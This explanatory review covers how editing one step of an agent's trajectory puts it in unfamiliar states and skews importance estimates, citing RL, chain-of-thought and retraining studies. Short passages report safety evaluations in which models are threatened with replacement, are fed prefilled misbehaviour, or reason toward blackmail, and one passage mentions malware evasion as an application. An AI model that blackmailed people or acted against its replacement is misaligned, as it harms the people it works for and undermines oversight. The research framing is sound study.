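# Off-distribution artifacts in counterfactual tests of sequential agents

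## How changing one step takes an agent into unfamiliar situations

A sequential agent is a computer program that acts in steps, where each action changes the situation it faces next. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a language model (a system that has learned to continue text) that reasons in writing, calls a search tool, reads the result and continues. To find out which steps made an agent succeed or fail, researchers usually change a step and see whether the outcome changes. They delete a line of reasoning, replace the agent's move with a random one, or insert text into its record that it never wrote.

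Changing one step can leave the agent in a situation that it never met in training and would never reach by itself. The agent may then do badly because the situation is unfamiliar, even if the step mattered little. The part of a test result that comes from this unfamiliarity is an *off-distribution artifact*. The "distribution" is the range of situations an agent normally meets and how often it meets them. Researchers disagree about how much the artifact matters and how to avoid it.

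### Trajectories, policies and tests that change a step

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what has happened so far, usually by giving each option a probability. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run; for a language model it includes the written reasoning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the standard process that links the two. The environment draws a first state, the agent draws an action from its policy in that state, the environment draws the next state given both, and so on to the end of the run. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a long product, with π for the policy, P for the environment, s for states and a for actions:

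P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · P(s₃|s₂,a₂) ⋯

A *counterfactual test* changes part of a trajectory and compares the outcome with the unchanged case. Suppose an evaluator makes a *direct edit* at step 5, replacing the agent's action with a random one. In the formula for the trajectory's probability, only the factor π(a₅|s₅) changes. The agent follows the same policy π at every later step, but it may now have to apply that policy in states it has never seen.

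Researchers use such tests to check explanations, evaluate behaviour and support causal claims about particular steps. A *fidelity test* checks an explanation. If a tool has picked out the few moves that supposedly decided a game, the tester removes those moves and measures how far performance falls. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to produce the explanation. It randomizes the agent's action at a time step and uses the change in final reward to measure that step's importance. In Pong, a random move has almost no effect just after the agent has sent the ball away, but will probably lose the point if made as the ball arrives.

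Behavioural evaluations change a model's situation to find out what it would do where safety is at stake. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. Only some of them include a threat that the research will lead to the model's replacement, so that evaluators can measure the threat's effect. Other evaluators write misbehaviour into the model's past turns and check whether the model continues it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether it had written such turns, and it denied writing 88% of them. They had no genuine misaligned histories for comparison.

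A causal claim about a step is a statement such as "this sentence in the reasoning led the model to blackmail". *Thought Branches* (2025) studies such claims. In a causal claim, an artifact makes the estimated effect too large or too small. In a fidelity test, it can raise an explanation's score for picking steps where the agent is easily disrupted. In a behavioural evaluation, it can make the model's reaction to an unfamiliar history look like its normal behaviour.

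### Why the damage can grow after the edit

Researchers first ran tests of this kind on image classifiers. To learn which part of a photograph affects the classification, they alter a patch and see whether the output changes. The altered photograph may resemble nothing in the training set, which may cause the classifier to misclassify it, but the test ends after that one output. An agent, however, goes on to act from the edited state. Its action produces another state, which may be even less like its training data if the action was a poor one.

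Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's recorded actions, has quantified this effect. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider an imitator that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits. Its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε, because the first mistake may take it to states absent from the expert's record, where nothing limits its error rate. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes always left the imitator in familiar states.

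The harm an error does depends on how easily the expert could recover from it. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε on the extra cost for an imitator that errs at rate ε on the states it reaches itself, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if it can't, u may be as large as T.

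Foster and colleagues later proved that training with the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for language models, often avoids quadratic growth. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state and the imitator uses one rule at every step, the lost reward grows linearly with the length of the run. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range, the lost reward does not grow with length. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied continuous actions, such as the commands to a robot's motors. They constructed systems that damp out small disturbances by themselves, but in which any smooth, deterministic imitator still makes an error that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

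Even the favourable theorems give little assurance to someone running a counterfactual test, because they cover mistakes that an agent makes rarely and in its own runs. An evaluator who forces a strange action guarantees the mistake, and the agent's error rate in ordinary runs is a poor guide to what it will do next.

A language model also continues to see the edited step, because it generates every later step from the text so far. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and replaced their past answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in models of more than 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect when the record had no errors. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were unaffected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on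 task success may have weakened the tendency to continue whatever the text contains, or that the models rely less on earlier turns because the software removes their earlier reasoning.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, number the lines of a 400-step ledger without written reasoning. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's own record by 10, at around step 100. Sixteen to 20 steps later, the model was still counting from the false number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. The model had never produced such a false record by itself, yet it continued from it smoothly, so evaluators cannot rely on visible confusion to warn them that an edit has put an agent in an unfamiliar situation.

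### A courier with three routes

An invented example shows which part of a test result is the artifact. In it, a courier agent carries parcels across a building and chooses a route at the entrance.

| Route | How often the courier takes it | Courier's success | Success of an agent practised on all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right corridor | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
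| Stairs | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

When the courier chooses its own route, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.89. To measure how much this choice matters, an evaluator replaces it with a uniformly random one. The success probability drops by 0.29, to (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.60, and the evaluator marks the choice as a critical step.

An agent that has the courier's habits but has practised on the stairs also has a normal success rate of 0.89. In the same test, under random choice, it scores (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.85, a fall of 0.04. The other 0.25 of the courier's fall is the artifact. It equals the one-third chance that the edit sends the courier up the stairs, multiplied by the 0.75 by which the courier does worse there than the practised agent.

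The size of the artifact therefore depends a good deal on the details of the edit. Cheng and colleagues require the random action to differ from the one the agent chose. Under that rule the courier ends up on the stairs half the time and the artifact grows to 0.375, though the courier and the building are the same.

This courier really does succeed with probability only 0.10 when forced up the stairs, so the full 0.29 is the right figure for someone who wants to know how it copes with forced detours. The figure is misleading when the evaluator takes it as the importance of the choice between routes. In practice, the evaluator also lacks the last column of the table, because nobody has trained the practised agent.

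### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did train such agents, for a video game. They began by sorting states according to how an agent could come to be in them:

- *On-policy* states are those that the agent reaches, with a probability above some small threshold, by following its own policy from the normal start.
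- *Off-policy* states are those that some policy reaches with a probability above the threshold but this agent's policy does not.
- *Unreachable* states are valid states of the environment that no policy reaches from the normal start.

For the courier, both corridors are on-policy and the stairs are off-policy. If no route led from the entrance to a certain storeroom, a run that started inside it would start in an unreachable state. Witty and colleagues count a state as valid only if the rules of the environment determine what can happen next, so a screen of random pixels is not a valid state.

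*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) defines a reachable state in nearly the same way, but accepts any probability above zero. Language models typically give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so without a threshold hardly any text would count as off-policy.

Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar, an Atari game much like Pac-Man, so that they could alter its contents directly. The player walks a grid of line segments, earns reward the first time it covers each segment, and loses if it touches one of five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates from the screen pixels how much reward each action will bring and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

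They made off-policy states after 100 to 900 steps of play, either by forcing the agent to take 10 or 20 random actions or by having it take over a game from a person or a different agent. Before play began, they changed one feature of the board at a time to make unreachable states. They also trained a new agent on each altered version as a benchmark of its difficulty.

| Change to the board | Reward of an agent trained on the altered game, as a share of the baseline |
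|---|---|
| One new line segment | 94% |
| Player starts on a random tile | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

In the example that opens the paper, Witty and colleagues changed the board only by filling in a single segment. The original agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the board was, if anything, closer to completion than the normal one. Across all the experiments, filled segments and random starts hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had covered one segment.

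The benchmark agents reached 77% and 90% of the baseline reward in those two conditions, so the boards were not hard in themselves. The original agent lacked practice on them. A little of the missing 23% was unavoidable, since up to four of the 88 segments no longer gave any reward. The 14% for removed enemies is odd, because fewer enemies should make the game easier. A training run that went wrong would produce the same figure, so this result is little evidence about difficulty either way.

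Two other measurements support this interpretation. In normal play, the agent's estimates of its future reward were slightly too high or too low, but in off-policy and unreachable states they were consistently too high. Witty and colleagues also compared the network's last-layer activity in altered states with its activity in training states, and found that it was furthest from any training activity in the states where the agent played worst. Unreachable states harmed play more than off-policy ones, which suggests that, at least in this game, altering the agent's surroundings is riskier than forcing a few odd moves on it. Agents whose training games had opened with 50 random moves were less affected.

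The evidence so far covers one game and one old family of agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended it to 15 Atari games, each in a variation that they expected people to find no harder than the original. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Human volunteers, after 10 to 15 minutes of training on the original, improved on 13. People are a looser standard of comparison than the benchmark agents they replace here, because they bring a lifetime of other experience to the altered game.

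Their account of Pong explains how a mild change can have such a large effect. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent and ignoring the ball. In familiar states, this strategy produces the same moves as watching the ball, so nobody can tell the two apart. If the opponent is frozen while the ball is on its way back, an agent that watches the opponent has nothing to guide it during the return.

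In these games, unfamiliarity made the agent fail, which would make an edited step look more important than it was. With language models, it can make the step look less important. *Thought Branches* replaced sentences in the reasoning of models that might go on to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing in a test scenario. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or context, changed the rates of both behaviours only slightly, and the model often ignored or soon overrode them. Replacements sampled from the model's own policy had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour entirely. The courier would be doing the same as these models if it turned round at the foot of the stairs and took the left corridor instead. Choosing at random would then lead to a loss of about 0.02, compared with 0.04 for the practised agent.

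## The case for deleting, randomizing and rewriting steps directly

A direct edit may put an agent in an unfamiliar situation, and there is a good argument that it should. In Pong, for instance, ordinary play hid an agent's reliance on its opponent's paddle, and researchers could expose that reliance only by freezing the opponent. In causal terms, an intervention sets a variable regardless of what would normally determine it, so it no longer changes with its usual causes. An evaluator who allows only steps the agent might have taken itself can compare those steps with one another but learns nothing about other steps.

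In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used such an intervention to test an explanation based on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the screen regions that most affect an agent's output. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the map was intense around a gap in the wall. This fitted the popular explanation that these agents learn to aim at gaps, but when the researchers mirrored the wall, the intensity did not follow the gap. They also found that, of 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other papers had based on such maps, only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

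Their work also helps separate better edits from worse ones. Blurring pixels produces an image that no game state would produce, so the network's response to it may be meaningless. If the game state is changed instead, the game still renders the screen normally. By this standard, forcing an action is a fairly clean edit, because the move is legal and the environment computes its consequences as usual.

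Direct edits also take little work. Choosing a random action doesn't require a model of what the agent might plausibly have done, and deleting a sentence doesn't require writing a replacement. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) points out that explanation methods trained on recorded runs are limited in what they can measure about states those runs don't include.

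Deployed agents also encounter accidents and outside text. A robot may slip, and a language model with tools continues from search results, program output and documents that it did not write. If an agent fails badly after one such disturbance, its owner will want to know, even if the situation was off-distribution.

### Importance as the damage done by random actions

StateMask is the most developed version of this approach for agents that play games or control machines. Cheng and colleagues need no access to the agent's internals, only its observations and the actions it chooses in response. The procedure runs as follows:

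1. They freeze the agent and treat it as part of the environment. Then they add a second network, the mask network, which sees the same state as the agent.
2. At each time step the agent proposes an action and the mask network outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent's action stands. If it outputs 1, a random action takes its place.
3. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the mask network so that the agent's expected total reward stays as close as possible to what it was without masking. The network must also randomize at least a set share of steps. Without that requirement it could preserve the reward perfectly by never intervening.
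4. After training, the probability that the network outputs 0 in a state serves as that state's importance.

The method minimizes |η(π) − η(π̄)|, where η is the expected total reward, π̄ is the agent's own policy, and π is the policy of the agent and mask network together. Cheng and colleagues tried it in ten environments, including pole balancing, Pong, StarCraft II, Connect 4 and the Chinese card game DouDizhu. Masking changed the expected reward by 5.17% on average and 14.98% in the worst case, so the network had mostly found steps where random actions do little harm.

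They then checked the other end of the ranking with a fidelity test from an earlier method called EDGE, which fits a statistical model to recorded runs and uses it to estimate how each step affected the final reward. The tester takes the top 10, 20, 30 or 40% of steps in a run by importance and finds the longest unbroken stretch among them. The agent replays its original actions up to that stretch, acts at random throughout it, and then follows its own policy to the end. The score is

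log(d/d_max) − log(l/L)

where d is the size of the change in reward, d_max is the largest change possible, l is the number of randomized steps and L is the length of the whole run. It is the logarithm of a ratio between two shares: the share of the reward that changed and the share of the run that the tester randomized. If randomizing a tenth of a run costs half the possible reward, the score is log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means that the stretch mattered only in proportion to its length. Because d is an absolute value, a stretch where random actions help the agent scores as well as one where they hurt it.

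Across 500 runs per agent, StateMask scored higher in every game and at every cut-off than EDGE and two methods based on the agent's own estimates of future reward. Its lead over EDGE was clearest in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long runs.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified StateMask's training. It assumes that in every state a random action is, on average, no better than the agent's own. Randomizing can then never raise the expected reward, so the absolute value in the objective is unnecessary. The mask network instead maximizes the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus for each step it randomizes. In four simulated robot-movement tasks and four applications (cryptocurrency mining, network defence, driving, and altering malware to evade detection), the fidelity scores were comparable with StateMask's, and training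 took 16.8% less time on average. The assumption seems least likely to hold in the states that masking itself creates. The Amidar agents of Witty and colleagues, for example, mostly stood still in unfamiliar states, where a random move might well have helped.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, skip the explanation and define the damage itself as the quantity of interest. The *true criticality* of time step t is

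c(t, n; π) = E_π[R] − E_π′[R]

where E is an average over possible runs and R is the total reward from step t onward, with later rewards counting a little less. The altered policy π′ acts at random for n steps from t and then returns to the agent's policy π. To estimate criticality, Grushin and colleagues save the game at step t and let the agent play on normally. They reload it many times, force n random actions each time, and subtract the average reward from the normal one. They also cut each run off after a fixed number of steps. If each later step is worth 0.99 of the one before, and the expected effect on reward stays steady over time, 459 steps are enough to keep the expected error below 1%. The method needs an environment that either behaves identically every time or lets the researcher save and reload its state.

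Their random draw can repeat the action the agent would have chosen, whereas StateMask's draw excludes that action. As with the courier, this difference changes the measured loss, so importance scores from the two methods are not on the same scale.

Such simulations are too slow to run while an agent is working. Grushin and colleagues therefore relate criticality to a quick measure based on how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst. They use this measure to derive a *safety margin*, which is the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen tolerance. For an agent playing Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, 47% of losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, compared with the roughly 5% expected if margins were unrelated to failure. Although this result comes from one agent in one game, it is the best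 evidence for random-action tests among the results on control agents, because the losses occurred in ordinary play and not while actions were being randomized.

Editing steps directly is also useful for deciding when to watch an agent. A supervisor needs to know the full harm a few bad actions would do at a given moment, including any harm that arises because those actions take the agent off-distribution.

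### When the explainer and the test share an edit

StateMask's fidelity scores are weaker evidence than they look when the purpose is to explain why a run succeeded. Cheng and colleagues trained the mask network by randomizing actions and watching the reward, then scored it the same way. EDGE and the value-based methods were not trained for this test. The scores do show that the mask network predicts the effect of random actions well, which is an achievement in games as complex as StarCraft II. But they would look the same whether a large effect came from the importance of the step or from the agent's inability to handle the states that followed.

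That helplessness is a real possibility because the stretches can be long. Witty and colleagues put their Amidar agents in off-policy states with only 10 or 20 random moves, and forty per cent of a long game can contain far more moves than that.

The courier example shows how the ranking goes wrong. Suppose the courier also has to choose whether to deliver the parcel to a person, a locker or a desk. It has practised every option, and choosing among them at random lowers the success of the whole run by 0.15. The table compares this step with the choice of route, assuming a run of ten steps in which the tester randomizes one.

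| Randomized step | Courier's loss | Practised agent's loss | Courier's fidelity score | Practised agent's fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route at the entrance | 0.29 | 0.04 | 1.06 | −0.92 |
| Handover | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

An explainer trained on random actions will rank the route first and score well on the fidelity test for doing so. But for an agent that can cope with the stairs, the handover matters almost four times as much as the route. An explainer that ranked the handover first would describe the delivery task more accurately but score lower on the test.

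Changing the score would not help, because the problem is in d itself. Grushin and colleagues noticed another gap in EDGE's version of the test and in similar evaluations. Testers disturb the steps that an explanation ranks highly, so they catch a step that it wrongly calls important but tend to miss an important step that it ranks low. If an explainer names the route but overlooks the handover, the test does not penalize the omission.

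Cheng and colleagues offer some independent support for StateMask. They showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty shoot-out with the critical moments marked, and asked which method best matched their intuition. Of these, 71% chose StateMask when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% when it was not. This was a convenience sample, and intuition about a football game is a loose standard, but it does not depend on random actions. The researchers also resumed training from the steps that each method had marked as critical. With StateMask's steps, win rates rose by 0.47 to 2.42 percentage points in the four games they report in most detail, more than with any other method's steps.

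The later work on RICE includes a sharper version of this check. Cheng and colleagues mixed the usual starting states with states from the agent's own runs, chosen either by the mask network or at random, and continued training from this mix. They measured reward without any masking. In the driving task, reward rose from 10.30 to 11.72 with randomly chosen states and to 17.03 with states chosen by the mask network. In the network-defence task, the agent got worse with randomly chosen states but improved with those chosen by the mask network. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two methods produced rewards of 3,649 and 3,664, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs.

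So the mask network finds states that are worth practising from, at least in some tasks, but this fits both readings. The moments before an agent gets lost are good places to practise whether or not the original decision mattered much for the task. Cheng and colleagues note that a state can count as critical even when the agent already takes the best action there.

### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

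Language models gave researchers something new to edit, the *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Researchers have usually asked whether the answer depends on that reasoning or whether the model would have given the same answer anyway. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used four tests that became the pattern for later work.

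| Test | Edit | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off partway | Answers at once |
| Adding mistakes | Have a language model put an error into one step | Rewrites the rest of the reasoning, then answers |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning | Rewrites the rest of the reasoning, then answers |
| Filler tokens | Replace all the reasoning with rows of dots | Answers at once |

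Their example is the calculation of 5!, or 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. If someone changes the written reasoning to give the product as 100, a model that relies on the text will answer 100, while one that has worked out the answer outside the text will still answer 120.

The results varied widely by task. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of the work, reports that answers depended most on the written reasoning in AQuA and LogiQA, two sets of reasoning problems, and least in ARC and OpenBookQA, which mainly test knowledge. Larger models relied on their reasoning less on most tasks. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning when it cannot do the task without it. The filler and paraphrase tests gave evidence against the ideas that reasoning helps merely by giving the model more computation or by carrying hidden information in its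 exact wording.

These experiments were a sensible start, and the finding on model size would be hard to explain by unfamiliar input alone, but they have several weaknesses as measurements of a single step. Early answering removes everything after the cut, so it shows roughly where the answer becomes settled but not which sentence settled it. It also puts the model in the unusual position of answering in the middle of a derivation. A row of dots is even more unusual input. If the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning, the model may have needed the reasoning, or it may have handled the dots badly. If the answer stays the same after an inserted mistake, the model may never have used that step, or it may have used it, noticed the error and fixed it while rewriting the rest.

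Researchers still use the filler test, but in a modified form. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain of thought with a single set of three dots, because earlier work had found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. If repeating the dots alters the measurement, the older version was partly measuring the model's reaction to the dots. The revised test scores 1 if the model's answer changes and 0 if it does not. Because the model's answer is partly random, the result of a single comparison can also flip by chance.

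### Models that recover

Much larger experiments have since measured how models trained to reason at length respond to edits. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine such models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They interrupted each chain of thought at about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length, changed it, discarded everything after the change, and had the same model write eight continuations. Including those on science and logic problems, the models produced 2.9 million continuations.

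The study used seven edits. Two were meant to be harmless and either added a correct step written by another model or paraphrased all the reasoning so far. Two added noise by scattering random characters through a step or replacing it with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were hostile and inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought.

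The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least reliably. Two of the strongest models kept more than 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps separated by their own reasoning. Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt, but the share jumped immediately after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. For example, after a paragraph about slavery was inserted into its algebra, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and continued solving it.

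Accuracy does not show how the inserted text affected the length of the reasoning. The table gives the change for four of the models, not counting the inserted text.

| Model | Correct step from another model | Wikipedia paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +665% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +54% | −62% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +167% | −44% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +625% | +331% |

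After each of the seven edits, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote at least four times as much as before, even when the edit was a correct and relevant step. The most likely cause is the interruption and restart rather than the content of the edit. An evaluator who took the extra length as a sign that the edited step was important would be measuring an artifact.

Paraphrasing the reasoning kept its meaning but lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the hostile ones. The paraphrases removed most of the hesitation, and the models continued in the same confident tone, expressing doubt about half as often as normal. Someone who rewrites a step in their own style to test its content could easily mistake an effect of the tone for an effect of the content.

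The models' recovery in von Recum and colleagues' experiment shows that the answer seldom depended on one step surviving intact, but it cannot show that the edited step had no part in producing the original answer. The model could redo the lost work because it still had the question and, under every edit except the paraphrase, its own correct earlier steps in view. Von Recum and colleagues had also chosen problems that every model could solve. Their design is well suited to their own aim, which was to measure robustness.

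### The same edit, different models

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found models much less robust to a stronger distraction. They ran two tests on 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The first measures recovery. They cut off a model's reasoning on a question, added a short phrase of the kind models use to correct themselves, and followed it with the first fifth of the same model's reasoning on a different question. All 15 models had solved the test questions in all eight attempts. After the distraction, they solved an average of 74.9% of the mathematics questions and 59.1% of the coding questions.

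The model wrote the distractor itself but would almost never write it at that point, so the experiment is unusually useful for separating the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of an unfamiliar situation. When Li and Goyal took the distractors from other models instead, average recovery in mathematics was 74.4%, practically the same as with the model's own text. In this experiment, recovery hardly depended on which model wrote the distractor, but changing the subject in the middle of a problem did affect it.

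The position of the distraction made a large difference for some models. R1-Qwen-32B recovered in 21.0% of cases when the distraction came at the start, and in 70.5% when it came a fifth of the way through. Models mostly restate the question in their opening lines and do little to solve it. But when Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, recovery at the start rose to 74.5%. An evaluator who overwrote the opening might conclude that it contained a vital inference, when the model had only lost its reminder of the task.

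The differences between models matter most to anyone measuring a step's importance. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best average score on the mathematics benchmarks, recovered in 33.4% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller and weaker model, recovered in 98.4%. Both had reliably solved all the questions before the edit. Much of the edit's effect therefore reflects how a model handles interruptions, which has little to do with the problem or the reasoning the edit displaced.

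Li and Goyal traced part of this behavior to training. Small models trained on AM-Thinking's correct solutions recovered less often than those trained on QwQ's or Qwen3's, although they did about equally well on ordinary problems. Further training with reinforcement learning improved recovery in the models trained on AM-Thinking's solutions by 15.3 to 28.9 points and their ordinary accuracy by 5.4 to 7.6. The same edit on the same task would have had a much smaller effect after this training than before.

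The second test measures whether a model can use correct guidance. It inserts the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning on problems that the tested model solves at most once in eight attempts. This should help if the model lacks only an insight, but on the mathematics problems that all the tested models found hard, none solved more than 9.2%. Even these success rates overstate how well the models use guidance, because some inserted passages already contained the answer. On each model's own set of hard problems, where success averaged 26.7%, 18.6% of the passages did.

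Li and Goyal considered whether unfamiliar text caused the failures. They gave the models the same kind of guidance on problems they could already solve, saw success rates of 98% or more, and concluded that the models' abilities were the limit. This control shows that unfamiliar text alone does not disrupt a model. But a model can ignore the guidance on an easy problem and solve it unaided, so unfamiliar text could still matter on hard problems. A model's failure to benefit from a correct step is therefore weak evidence that the step was unimportant to the stronger model that wrote it.

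Von Recum and colleagues saw near-perfect recovery and Li and Goyal saw much less, probably in large part because Li and Goyal inserted more text. The first study replaced one step with the brief opening of an unrelated chain of thought, while the second inserted a fifth of an entire unrelated solution. QwQ-32B, which both studies tested, recovered almost every time in the first and in 79.7% of cases in the second. On a harder set of questions, Li and Goyal doubled the length of the distraction at the start of the reasoning, and recovery by their smallest R1 model fell from 24.0% to 11.6%. No length is the right one for measuring a step's importance, so an evaluator can get a large or small effect at the same point in the reasoning by choosing how much to insert.

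### Reasoning that steers a car

Some edits reveal more because they let researchers predict a particular wrong action, not just a loss of performance. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that takes in images of the road, writes its reasoning and then picks a direction. They kept the images fixed and replaced the reasoning with a standard passage that did not match the scene. The model's F1 score for navigation, which penalizes both wrong and missed choices, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

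A passage unrelated to the road might simply confuse the model, so Lin and colleagues also kept the model's own description of the scene and randomly inverted its direction words. The F1 score fell to 16.80%. Confusion is a less likely explanation here because almost all of the text was the model's own, and they conclude that the model follows the directions in its reasoning. An F1 score measured against the correct direction does not quite prove this. To settle the question, they would need to measure how often the model turned in the direction given in the altered text.

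The same edits had much less effect when the model had to plot a path to a target. Its average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched passage and to 1.88 with the inverted directions. The written reasoning can evidently strongly affect one kind of output and barely affect another, so researchers who report that "the reasoning matters" need to specify for which decision.

A claim that an agent depends on its written reasoning also needs to say what the alternative is. A version of the model that drove without any written reasoning scored 73.49%, slightly better than the version that reasoned. The model could therefore navigate well without reasoning, yet its performance collapsed when it had reasoning in view and that reasoning was corrupted. A large drop after a replacement shows that the agent acts on the text, but not that it needed the text to act well. Lin and colleagues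 also caution that the collapse does not make the reasoning the sole source of the decision.

They also replaced the reasoning with an equal length of padding, a meaningless filler symbol. For the ordinary model, the probability of the correct direction was about six times higher with the reasoning than with the padding. For a model trained with the decision before the explanation in half its examples, the ratio was only about 1.4, although the two models navigated almost equally well, at 72.14% and 71.71%. The second model may have learned to rely less on its reasoning, or its training may just have prepared it to decide without any. The padding test can't distinguish between these explanations.

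## Retraining so that the edited input is familiar

Researchers can make edited inputs familiar to a model by training it on them before the test. Suppose a driving model has had plenty of practice driving without written reasoning and still navigates badly when the reasoning is missing. Unfamiliarity is then a poor explanation for the failure, and the reasoning probably held information the model needed.

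Some researchers remove part of the input and train a new model without it, for each removal they want to test. Others train a single model on inputs with random parts missing and use it for all their tests. The first method shows whether a model can learn the task without the removed part, while the second shows how much worse one particular model, which normally has that part, performs without it.

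### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), to check methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier.

1. They train a classifier and use the method under test to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
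2. In each image they replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with a uniform average colour.
3. They train a new classifier from scratch on the edited training images and measure its accuracy on the edited test images. They do this five times, because training runs differ by chance.
4. They compare the result with the accuracy after removing pixels at random. A good ranking should cause a larger fall.

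On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a classifier trained on unedited images was right 76.68% of the time. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. Classifiers trained on such edited images reached 63.53%, which reduced the drop from about 76 points to about 13.

Retraining also changed the results for the explanation methods. Three common methods seemed to find important pixels in the ordinary deletion test, but after retraining they did no better than random rankings, and often worse. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random.

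To check the procedure itself, Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which they knew the right ranking. Each example has 16 features, generated by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the label depends only on whether z is positive. Here a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers, while z, η and ε are random. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only four features contain any trace of z. Hooker and colleagues then ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features from the top, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 had gone.

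### Training one model to cope with removal

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) agree in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the edited inputs should be familiar, but they give a different reason. They argue that when a single trained model's confidence falls after someone replaces features, the replacement clearly caused the fall. A model to which the edited input was familiar would be a different model.

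They object that such explanations mislead readers, who expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator replaces the word with a blank marker. The blank never appeared in the training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights. Every importance score then depends on that output.

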